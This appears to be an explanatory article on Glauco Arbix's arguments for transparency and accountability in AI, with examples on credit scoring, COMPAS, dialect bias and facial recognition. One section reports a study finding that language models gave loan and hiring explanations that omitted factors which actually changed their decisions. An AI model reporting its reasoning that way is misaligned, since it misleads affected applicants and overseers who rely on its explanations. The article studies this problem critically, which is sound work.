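# Glauco Arbix on transparency and ethics as the basis of trustworthy AI

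## Who is Glauco Arbix, and what has he written on AI ethics?

Glauco Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist and full professor at the University of São Paulo (USP) who has written on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019. His main text on the subject is a 2020 article in the journal *Novos Estudos CEBRAP*, *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética*, which the journal translates as *Transparency at the Heart of Building an Ethical AI*. He argues that societies will trust AI only if people can find out how it reaches its decisions and someone answers for the results.

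He came to the topic from innovation policy. According to USP's page *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, he has worked both at the university and in the federal government. From 2003 to 2006 he was president of Ipea, the federal institute for applied economic research, and also coordinated a strategic affairs unit under the Presidency. From 2011 to 2015 he ran Finep, the federal agency that funds innovation. At USP he heads the Observatory for Innovation. He also heads the humanities area of the Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to the profile *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix* from FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. The center is a joint venture of USP, IBM and FAPESP. His 2020 author's note calls the area he heads "AI and Society".

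Glauco Arbix is a scholar of innovation, a field that studies how a technology spreads through an economy, who gains from it and what the state can do about it. In *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital?*, an essay on innovation in the digital age, he observed that nearly all governments now treat technology as an essential asset for national development. He similarly told students in *Perspectivas para a CT&I no Brasil* (2021), a lecture on Brazilian science policy, that countries putting science, technology and education first will have a chance at a prominent place in the world.

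This background shows in his ethics. He treats mistrust of AI as a practical problem as well as a moral one. In a graduate lecture, *Ética, a nova fronteira da IA* (2019), he said that lack of trust was among the main obstacles to faster uptake of AI, citing "several surveys" that he did not name. He also wants rules that protect society without stifling research, which he spent four years funding.

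Arbix's technical claims are mostly second-hand, and he is open about this. In 2020 he settled for a loose definition of AI, partly because of "the limitations of the author". In a December 2025 speech, *De olho no futuro*, he said that he and his colleagues could not design new algorithms but could find people who can.

### The texts, from 2019 to 2025

Arbix opened the 2019 lecture with a riddle that could be mistaken for a description of AI, but whose answer was the bureaucracy in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. He asked his students to imagine a complex, opaque system with an enormous impact on people's lives. It collects and combines data about people, usually without their knowledge. It helps to build an unequal labour market using unclear criteria, and nobody readily accepts responsibility for its decisions.

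The comparison is loose, since the novel is not really about unequal labour markets, but it quickly makes the sociologist's point that institutions were opaque and dodged responsibility long before they had computers. Later slides cover errors in facial recognition and the scoring of citizens in China. They also include a line he turned into a title two years later, that algorithms have no ethics, morals, values or ideology, but we do.

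Arbix developed the 2020 article from this material. He reused most of the lecture's title as a section heading and opened the article with the quotation from the novelist Ian McEwan that had closed the lecture. He added definitions, an account of how deep learning works, the argument for transparency and proposals for public policy.

A year later Cozman, Plonski and Neri (2021) published largely the same text as a chapter in *Inteligência Artificial*, a collection that began with an interdisciplinary event at USP. Its new title was "Algoritmos não são inteligentes nem têm ética, nós temos" ("Algorithms are not intelligent and have no ethics, we do"). One small change made the text more dismissive of AI. In 2020 Arbix wrote that the AI of the day "still crawls" when it comes to emotions, thought or self-awareness, which suggested that it might one day progress. In the chapter he wrote that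 it "has little to do with" them.

The page reference "Arbix (2021, p. 71)", which occurs in Brazilian communication research, is almost certainly a misprint for page 271 of this chapter, where the quoted sentence on the wartime origins of AI appears. Arbix also wrote another essay on AI in these years, "O novo ciclo tecnológico, a inteligência artificial e o Brasil", for a volume from the research centre Cebrap. Sesc São Paulo (2021), a cultural organisation, posted excerpts from it in December 2021.

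Arbix's next text, *Potencial e riscos da IA na ciência* (2024), came after the release of ChatGPT. It introduced an issue of *Revista USP* on AI in scientific research, with articles on health, climate, cities, farming, gender and law. Arbix calls AI the most powerful technology humanity has created, and he is clearly impressed by how fast scientists adopted it. In a survey of 1,600 scientists by the journal *Nature*, about 55% said they benefited from generative AI for editing and translating, and 58% thought that AI produces results that traditional tools cannot.

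His own examples are weaker evidence than the survey. He lists advances of 2023 that he says would "hardly" have come about without AI, including the first CRISPR gene-editing medicine, the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, a malaria vaccine, and AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein shapes. Arbix does not say what AI contributed to the other advances.

The latest texts date from 2 December 2025, when USP and Google launched a chair in responsible AI. Arbix spoke at the launch and co-wrote *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática* ("A responsible AI will not emerge automatically"), which announced the chair's programme in the business newspaper *Valor Econômico* (Pacheco, Freire and Arbix, 2025). Pacheco is an economist whom the chair's founders invited to lead it, and Freire is a senior director at Google.

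Other writers seem to have used this work only lightly. Communication scholars have drawn on the chapter for the history of AI. A column on the Brazilian legal site Migalhas, *humanidades e novas tecnologias*, cites the 2024 essay in support of "disruptive, innovative" thinking in the humanities. Neither draws on the argument about transparency. Rankless' *Glauco Arbix*, a page built on the OpenAlex database, lists 27 papers and 219 citations, with economic policy, global trade and innovation as the leading topics. Such databases probably undercount work in Portuguese, but his academic reputation seems to rest on work outside AI.

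### How a machine learns to recognise a dog

Most of what worries Arbix comes from machine learning, a family of techniques that build a program by fitting it to data, so that it finds patterns nobody wrote in as rules. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. That works for calculating a tax bill but not for recognising a dog. A rule such as "four legs, fur and a tail" also fits cats, and a dog behind a sofa may show none of the three. Arbix explains that machine learning needs thousands of pictures to recognise a dog, and powerful hardware to process them.

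The usual tool is a neural network, a design loosely inspired by the brain and made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result. The first layer receives the brightness and colour of every point in the photograph. The last layer gives a single number, which can serve as an estimate of the probability that the picture shows a dog.

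At first the weights are random, and so are the answers. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a poodle a probability of 0.3 of being a dog. The right answer is 1, so the error is large. For every weight, the training procedure works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands of these corrections, the network also does well on dogs that were not in the training pictures, which is the goal of training. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

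Nobody gave the program a description of a dog. What it has learned is stored in its weights, of which there may be millions, and no single weight stands for "ear" or "snout". An engineer can print out all of them and still be unable to say why the program counted one photograph as a dog and not another. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Arbix contrasts it with a decision tree, which is far easier to trace because it reaches its answer through a chain of explicit questions.

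He also distinguishes supervised learning, in which humans label the pictures beforehand, from unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm sorts unlabelled data by itself. He stresses that in both cases the algorithm sets the rules it will apply to new data. He goes a little far when he suggests that new inputs keep reshaping those rules without the operator's involvement, since many networks stop learning once they are in use and change only when someone retrains them. But his main point holds, because even a network that has stopped learning runs on rules that no person wrote.

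### What Arbix took AI to be in 2020

Arbix found no agreed definition of AI, and he blamed the word "intelligence" more than the word "artificial". He draws on the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi for his working definition of AI as an interactive system that can operate with some autonomy and learn by itself. In this account, the field's aim is to make machines act so that they *appear* to have human intelligence. He leaves open what goes on inside them.

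AI in this sense is, for him, less one invention than a "constellation" of general-purpose technologies, comparable to the steam engine, electricity and digital computing. Following the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, he gives such technologies four marks:

- they find uses in practically every sector of the economy
- they generate further innovations and improve performance wherever people apply them
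- they strengthen research and development
- they increasingly serve as basic tools for new discoveries and inventions

The last two overlap a good deal, and they interest an innovation scholar most because a technology that speeds up invention affects the growth of all other technologies. Arbix returned to this in 2024, citing a *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents which found that disruptive research had declined even as the number of papers grew. He considers four explanations for the decline, and thinks the one most relevant to AI is that existing methods and theories may be close to exhausted.

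The general-purpose view also explains the tone of the 2020 article. Arbix describes AI as a powerful transforming force and also a social artefact. Its course is not fixed in advance, because it is made by moral agents who live amid politics, inequality and ingrained habits. He says he will treat it neither as a new Frankenstein's monster that haunts its creators nor as just another technology.

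He was much less impressed by what AI systems could do on their own. Like many writers at the time, he divided the field in two. One part, narrow (or weak) AI, performs specific tasks within predefined limits. It could already recognise patterns, write texts, compose music and diagnose some diseases very precisely, but he thought it very weak compared with human intelligence. He described recognising a dog as a sophisticated statistical operation, "not a matter of reasoning". He wrote that a diet recommendation from a deep-learning system does not mean the same as one from a doctor who has compared blood-sugar levels and knows the patient. He called such AI "recycled intelligence", a phrase he borrowed from the computer scientist Michael Jordan.

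Strong (or general) AI would match humans across intellectual tasks. In discussing it, Arbix mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely writer falls in love with his computer's assistant, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the engineer Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to go further. He reported their view that superintelligent machines could threaten human existence, called this research "more than controversial", and left it for other works. He thought it enough to note that humanity was "very far" from AI of this kind, but gave no date for its arrival and no argument that it was far off. This let him write about the ethics of AI as a matter of discrimination, privacy and opaque decisions, and leave out loss of control over the machines.

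### Which of these premises have dated

AI systems in late 2026 are far more capable than those he described. The strongest models can work as agents, planning and carrying out long jobs by themselves, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

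The most outdated of Arbix's premises is that AI is narrow. He described separate systems for translation, diagnosis and music, but a single model can now do all three and also write software.

Arbix's inference that AI systems do not reason because they are "a statistical operation" no longer holds. The phrase still describes where the models come from, since developers make them by fitting networks to data. But if a person proved a long-open theorem, nobody would hesitate to call it reasoning. In the same sentence, Arbix also denied that the machines are conscious, which is a separate question that proving a theorem doesn't settle.

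Experts disagree about "very far". In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century. By that estimate, human-level AI could still be called distant, but hardly distant enough to dismiss in one sentence. The general-purpose premise, by contrast, looks stronger now than when he wrote it.

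Arbix's view of AI has also changed, though he has not returned to his old estimate. In 2020 he counted thought among the things that remained typically human. In 2024 he described AI as still in its "first infancy", with its features yet to settle. In his December 2025 speech he said that for the first time in history a technology was drastically cutting the cost of cognition, and that it was entering areas people had until recently considered a human monopoly. His middle position has changed much less. He told the same audience that he and his colleagues were neither dazzled by AI nor "neo-Luddites" who see an apocalypse on the horizon, and that the course of the technology is still in dispute.

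## Why does Arbix put transparency at the centre of AI ethics?

Arbix puts transparency first because he thinks people cannot find or fix the other ethical faults of an AI system unless they can see how it decides. His 2020 article spreads the argument over several pages. Put together, it has four steps:

1. A deep-learning system sets its own decision rules as it learns from data.
2. Even the people who built it cannot fully retrace how it reached a conclusion.
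3. Errors and bias are therefore hard to find and correct.
4. Societies will lose trust in such systems unless someone can explain and audit their decisions.

Machine learning systems, by design, set their own rules, and few computer scientists would deny that their makers struggle to retrace them. Arbix says errors can come from the designer's values, distorted data, a flawed architecture or ambiguous regulation. Someone who sees only a bad result can't easily tell which of these caused it. He adds that algorithms, which people at first presented as objective, have in some cases amplified human bias.

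The claim about trust is the weakest. Arbix's article opens with virtual assistants and instant translation, which worked so well that they became part of daily life. Hardly anyone asks how a translation app produces its results. The claim is more plausible in the narrower form he gives later, that algorithms with a high social impact will tend to lose credibility if nobody can get clear information about how they work. He gives the example of medicine, where unclear criteria put off both doctors and patients, especially when the treatment might be invasive and risky.

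### Transparency, explainability and auditability

Arbix uses "transparency" broadly, for openness about how people designed a system, what it learned from and how it reaches its results. Explainability lets a person trace how the system reached a given result. Auditability lets users or public bodies review, test and, when necessary, correct a system's decisions.

A bank can offer transparency, explainability or auditability without the other two. If it publishes a description of its training data, it is being transparent, even if it can't tell a refused applicant why it turned her down. If it can tell her that her debts were too high for her income, it has explained the decision. If a regulator can run thousands of test applications through the system and make the bank fix the problems it finds, the system is auditable. Arbix asks for all three but doesn't say which matters most when a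 bank can offer only one.

How much a bank can explain depends partly on the technique it uses. Arbix says decision trees and Bayesian networks are much easier to trace than neural networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links factors, such as income and missed payments, by stated probabilities, so a person can follow the calculation from one factor to the next. Size also matters, because nobody can take in a decision tree with thousands of branches.

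### Who counts as creditworthy?

Arbix's most useful example is an app that approves loans, because it shows that bias can enter before anyone touches the data. The programmers must first decide what the system should predict. Arbix calls this *credibilidade* (literally "credibility", but here roughly creditworthiness) and describes it as a slippery notion.

It could mean that a borrower never misses a payment, that she repays everything in the end, or that the bank makes a profit on her. Someone who often pays late but always pays the penalty fees doesn't meet the first definition, yet may be very profitable for the bank. Each definition labels past borrowers differently, so the system learns different rules and approves different applicants. The data can't settle which definition is right, because that depends on what the bank is trying to achieve and what it owes its customers.

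Arbix adds that lenders combine creditworthiness with other criteria, such as the profit margin they expect and the risk they will accept. Age, income, gender and schooling can also influence the result and bring society's prejudices into it. He concludes that the programmer has a great deal of power over the decision, and that this power was not always planned.

He supports this with a long quotation from Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, but the quotation is about unrepresentative training data, which is a different problem. The passage he needed comes later in the paper, where Barocas and colleagues write that formulating the problem, including defining what to predict, often brings in proxies and biases.

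But the quotation does raise a point that matters for lending. Even a representative sample may produce a model that works worse for a minority, because it contains fewer examples of how members of that minority behave. Here is an invented case, with 1,000 applicants in two groups:

| Group | Applicants | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 864 (96%) | 36 |
| B | 100 | 66 (66%) | 34 |
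| Both | 1,000 | 930 (93%) | 70 |

The bank could truthfully advertise 93% accuracy even though group B makes up a tenth of the applicants and suffers almost half of the errors. An auditor can discover this by comparing decisions with outcomes for each group, without needing to know how the system works internally.

The audit needs information that banks may lack, including which group each applicant belongs to. Barocas and colleagues point out that organisations may resist collecting this for reasons of privacy, cost or legal liability. Banks also can't easily tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so they might have to approve some borderline applicants at random or find out how refused applicants fared with other lenders. The audit also doesn't identify the cause of the failure it reveals.

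The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose work on harmful algorithms Arbix cites, isn't troubled by that last limit. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and tells critics to test for meaningful harm to the people affected. The philosophical article *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

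Arbix could reply that error rates are little use to an individual applicant who has been refused, because she needs a reason she can contest. Such a reason may be easier to give than a full account of the model. Barocas and colleagues suggest finding the smallest set of facts about her whose removal would have changed the result.

### Is accuracy worth the loss of transparency?

Arbix sees a "flagrant dilemma" in deep learning, because the complexity that makes it accurate also prevents its users, and even its creators, from seeing how it works. He doesn't resolve the dilemma, but asks whether accuracy can make up for the missing transparency. In a footnote he refers readers to "In Defense of the Black Box", a 2019 essay by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm. He closes by suggesting that if researchers can't make AI more transparent, they should look for ways beyond its current forms,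 however advanced.

Many high-stakes decisions may not require a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that the two must always conflict. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data come in meaningful categories such as age or income.

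Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learned model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

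For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Anyone can read these rules and object to them, for instance because they treat young men more harshly than young women. That is much harder with COMPAS because its formula is a trade secret. Arbix concentrates on systems that are too complex to follow, but the obstacle with COMPAS is secrecy. Rudin thinks people could probably understand COMPAS if its owner published the formula.

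Rudin also objects to the common practice of explaining a black box by building a simpler model that imitates it. The imitation can give the same answers using different factors. In the US data, age and criminal record correlate with race, so an imitation might predict arrests from race even if the original never used race. A judge who relied on the imitation would be misinformed about how the original reached its result.

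Most of this helps Arbix. If a readable model does as well, a court or a bank has little excuse for using an unreadable one, and Rudin suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model would do as well. But it weakens his dilemma in credit, where he most needs it, because a credit application consists largely of income, debts and payment history. Barocas and colleagues, whom he quotes on credit, also mention work suggesting that people can inspect models without a loss of accuracy. The dilemma is more serious for images, speech and free text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into vision models too.

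Holm accepts that black boxes are opaque but argues that they are often worth using anyway. She would use one when a wrong answer would do little harm, when it gives the best results available, or when it can suggest new research. As an example of suggesting new research, she cites a network that learned to diagnose a diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina. Such a system could also identify the patient's sex, although nobody had noticed a difference between male and female retinas before, and researchers began to look for the reason.

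She also points out that people routinely accept human judgements without fully knowing where they came from. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar argument about science. Irrelevant features may unconsciously influence how a scientist classifies data, and she can't give a complete account of her thinking, but her colleagues can still have good reasons to trust her.

Arbix had partly anticipated this. He wrote that comparing AI's errors with human ones might console designers, and that AI might well do better than people in several fields. His best reply to Holm is to ask who gets the "best results". In the invented lending case, 93% might be better than the bank's own staff manage, but group B would still get bad service. Holm grants that a biased model may have hidden harms, and that her argument assumes a user who can work out what they are. However, Arbix's reply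 justifies audits more than explanations.

In sensitive areas such as health, Arbix falls back on human supervision, which he calls practically mandatory. Holm similarly thinks AI that reads mammograms causes little controversy partly because a doctor checks the answer. Supervision may be a weaker safeguard than they hope. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI systems that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the systems' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

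The philosopher Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects any general principle that AI must be explicable. Arbix cites the article, but only in his passage on how machines recognise dogs. Robbins argues that some decisions need an explanation, whoever or whatever makes them, and others don't. He would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but he doesn't need to know why she started dancing. He also doesn't think anyone needs an explanation from software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

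Arbix can accept all of that, since he is concerned with algorithms that have a high social impact. Robbins also has a more fundamental objection. Suppose a lender's system gives a reason for every refusal. The reason is useful only if a person can judge whether it is acceptable. But if we already know which reasons are acceptable, Robbins argues, we can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He would therefore keep machine learning out of loan decisions altogether, which is stricter than anything Arbix proposes.

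This "catch-22" isn't very convincing. A loan officer may know that income is a fair consideration and skin colour isn't, without knowing how much weight to give income against debts, savings and years in a job. Machine learning can work out the weights, and an explanation can still show that the system used a consideration nobody should accept.

Robbins is more persuasive about software that detects cancerous moles. It performs worse on dark skin, but not because it bases its diagnoses on skin colour. Comparing results across patients would reveal the problem, which an explanation of a single diagnosis would probably miss.

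A more modest principle would suit Arbix. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. That could allow the cardiac-arrest software. Robbins thought the explanation was mainly for the person using the algorithm, but Cheon thinks it should also give the people the algorithm affects good grounds for trust, which is very close to what Arbix wants.

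### Prejudice that a direct question misses

In his 2024 essay, Arbix discussed language models and cited *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). They tested whether models judge people differently for using African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans.

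The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each with a translation into standard American English. They put both versions into prompts about what a person who says it "tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. Since the paired tweets had the same meaning, any difference in the answers came from the dialect. The team also used unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but more realistic, and got broadly consistent results.

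They tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No real court would decide a case this way, and the newest model in the study dates from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in today's systems.

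The contrast with direct questions matters more for Arbix's argument. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models' top adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback (people's ratings of the model's answers). On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the hidden ones rose only from −1.15 to −1.03.

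Arbix's summary of the study is loose. He describes a test of five of the most popular chatbots, but the models tested included GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are not chatbots. He also says that more data and human feedback, meant to reduce bias, could have almost the opposite effect, but the researchers varied the size of the models, not the amount of data. Larger models showed more hidden prejudice, while human feedback mostly left it in place and made it harder to notice.

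Even so, the study supports him on auditability. Developers commonly tested for open racism, and a good score could have persuaded them they had solved the problem. Outside researchers found hidden racism by changing the input and comparing the outputs.

### Can a model explain its own decisions?

Language models can write out their reasoning in plain language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be informative, especially on complex tasks, where a model may need the written steps to reach its answer. But it can leave out things that affected the answer, so it may not resolve Arbix's dilemma.

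Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for what it leaves out. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their method has three parts:

1. A language model reads some of the applications and suggests factors that might influence the decision.
2. For each factor, the system writes two versions of an application, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes or reverses it.
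3. If the factor shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount, but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed, the researchers count it as an unverbalised bias.

On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A rejected applicant would have received a fluent and relevant explanation that omitted the factor that changed the decision.

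In the hiring task, all the unverbalised gender effects favoured women and all the unverbalised race effects favoured Black applicants, mostly by about 3 to 5 points. The dialect study found bias in the opposite direction, but the hiring task used newer models and its cues were mostly names and pronouns. An auditor can't assume that a bias found in one system or with one cue will carry over to another.

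Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. A third of the effects they detected had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may be noise. In many other cases the models did cite the factor that influenced them, so their written reasoning is worth reading even though it is incomplete. The method can detect only factors that the first language model suggests.

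Interpretability researchers instead look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts. Suppose they find a pattern that appears whenever an application mentions religion. This shows that the network has registered religion, but not that religion affected the loan decision. To test that, they can suppress the pattern and see whether the decision changes. Such experiments can reveal causes that the model's written reasoning omits, but they usually explain one piece of behaviour at a time. Researchers still can't trace everything that goes into a large model's decision, as explainability in Arbix's full sense would require.

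## Who does Arbix hold responsible for what an algorithm does?

Arbix holds people and institutions responsible for what an algorithm does, never the algorithm itself. He also thinks the makers of a system bear more responsibility as it becomes more autonomous.

Both views start from the idea of a socio-technical system, a technology together with the people and institutions that build, sell, use and regulate it. With the app that approves loans, a programmer defined creditworthiness, a company sold the software, a bank chose how much risk to accept, and a regulator may or may not have checked the results. A rule written only for the algorithm would apply to none of them. Arbix therefore wants ethical recommendations to target the social side of the system first. He says they make sense only if they get people and institutions to act responsibly and answer for what they do. He also warns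 that flaws in a system's technical design can undermine good ethical safeguards.

He also remarks that machines can be called trustworthy only as a metaphor, because only humans are trustworthy, "or are not". His Portuguese word, *confiabilidade*, covers both trustworthiness and reliability, but the remark is true only of trustworthiness. A lift can be reliable, but it can't keep or break a promise, so anyone who calls it trustworthy is talking about the firm that built it and the inspector who approved it. The remark is still a useful warning about the phrase "trustworthy AI", which can make a company's promises sound like a property of its product.

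### Does more autonomy mean more responsibility?

Some researchers have argued that designers become less responsible as their systems become more autonomous. Arbix calls this inconsistent and says the reverse is true. He argues that autonomous systems are ethically unpredictable because their designers either didn't equip them for moral reasoning or didn't tune them to society's values, and that autonomy therefore can't excuse the designers. The only other support he gives is that every society expects this of designers before it will trust the technology. That demand may be a good one, but the fact that societies make it doesn't show that it is fair.

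In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 philosophy article, Matthias starts from almost the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that we can justly blame people only for what they could control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. This works well for ordinary products. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

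A machine that learns while in use can fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift has no defect, since it learns by trial and error and some errors are unavoidable. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular wait. In a more serious example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be held responsible for everything they do. Society can give them up, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

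So unpredictability alone can't support Arbix's thesis. He also needs the premise that anyone who knowingly releases a system they can't predict is responsible for the consequences. Matthias comes close to this premise in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* it without proper warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point.

Martin (2017) argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* that a firm that develops an algorithm also decides how large a part people can play in the resulting decisions, so if it excludes them by design, it should answer for the ethical consequences. Martin (2019) adds in *Designing Ethical Algorithms* that developers who create inscrutable algorithms may be taking on accountability voluntarily.

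This defends the thesis only when the maker chose to make the system autonomous. Suppose a vendor sells a bank software meant to advise its loan officers, and the bank then dismisses the officers and lets the software decide. The system has become more autonomous, but the extra responsibility surely belongs to the bank.

Matthias is too quick to dismiss statistics. He says that knowing how 97% of lifts will perform doesn't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But a drug company can't predict which patient will react badly either, and people still expect it to know how common bad reactions are and to withdraw the drug if they are too common. Even if the maker of the robot pet didn't foresee the gallop, it could have foreseen that a machine free to change its gait might hit someone, and limited its speed.

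What remains of the gap mostly concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken:

- culpability, or blame for wrongdoing
- the everyday duty to explain one's actions to other people
- the duty of public bodies to explain theirs to citizens
- the active duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals

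Santoni de Sio and Mecacci place Matthias's argument under the first. Arbix never says which kind of responsibility grows with autonomy. His thesis is hard to defend for blame, since an engineer isn't guiltier just because her system surprised her. It is much easier to defend for the duty to prevent harm, because the less a user can intervene later, the more the maker has to do beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and corporations created gaps in blame before learning machines did. Arbix makes the same point with his riddle about Kafka.

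### Can everyone be responsible at once?

In his 2019 lecture, Arbix had instead emphasised that many people contribute to what an AI system does, so he favoured theories that share moral responsibility among designers, companies, regulators and even users. Without such theories, he said, insecurity, uncertainty and fear would continue to hold AI back. His slides closely follow an article in *Science* by Taddeo and Floridi (2018), who separate responsibility from what people intended or could control. They list designers, regulators and users, and Arbix added companies.

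This seems to conflict with the 2020 thesis. If four parties share responsibility, each might expect to carry a quarter of it, and the makers could blame the other three.

But the theory behind the lecture doesn't divide responsibility this way. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes that everyone whose actions helped cause a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. He illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. Cyclists may ride two abreast but not three, and in 1948 the Supreme Court held three cyclists who broke this rule all entirely responsible, because any of them could easily have put it right. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had tied up alongside three others where only three could moor side by side. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

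Everyone is therefore fully responsible by default, except those who could do little about the outcome. On this reading, Arbix's two positions fit together fairly well. As a system becomes more autonomous, its users become more like the first three boats. The makers don't have that excuse, because they can still retrain, restrict or withdraw the system. They were fully responsible from the start, so their responsibility doesn't grow, but fewer people share it with them.

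Arbix told his students that machines should legally remain tools and never be the responsible party, whereas Floridi's networks can include artificial agents, provided that they can learn and change their behaviour. Floridi also accepts that making everyone fully responsible could leave people too afraid of risk and stifle innovation. Arbix did not address this danger, though it should concern a former head of an innovation agency, and presented shared responsibility as a cure for fear.

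### The facial recognition case

Arbix's most striking example of a failure is partly wrong. In the 2020 article, he asks how anyone can ignore that San Francisco's facial recognition system identified black senators living in Washington as criminals. He appears to have garbled the details of a test he had quoted in his lecture slides a year earlier.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, ran the test in 2018 on Rekognition, a facial recognition service that Amazon was marketing to the police. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes the test, which cost $12.33. The group built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and then, using Amazon's default settings, searched it for the face of every member of the House and Senate.

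Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about 5%, to arrest photos. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour were wrongly matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. The numbers are small, and Snow doesn't give the racial make-up of the arrest photos, which could have affected the gap.

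Only three of the 28 were senators, and none of the three was black. The six members of the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, all sat in the House. The test didn't involve any system belonging to San Francisco. The mix-up may have arisen because the ACLU's northern California branch ran the test.

According to Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, Amazon said the ACLU hadn't used Rekognition correctly in its test. The default setting accepted a match at 80% confidence, and Amazon said it advised police to require at least 95%. A spokesperson told Axios' *Why it matters* (2018) that customers should use the service to support their own judgement, "not to make fully autonomous decisions".

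The point about the threshold is fair, since a stricter setting would normally produce fewer false matches, but it is weaker as a defence because Amazon chose the default. The ACLU adds in its press release *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018) that a sheriff's department in Oregon was comparing faces with arrest photos in much the same way. If a false match had led to a wrongful arrest, Amazon could have prevented it with a stricter default, and the police could have prevented it by changing the setting or checking the match. Under Floridi's rule, both Amazon and the police would be fully responsible.

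In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Arbix calls this a moratorium in his main text but correctly calls it a ban in a footnote. He says the city acted because the technology was unreliable, the legislation was imprecise and society wasn't ready. The ban doesn't cover private businesses or federal agencies.

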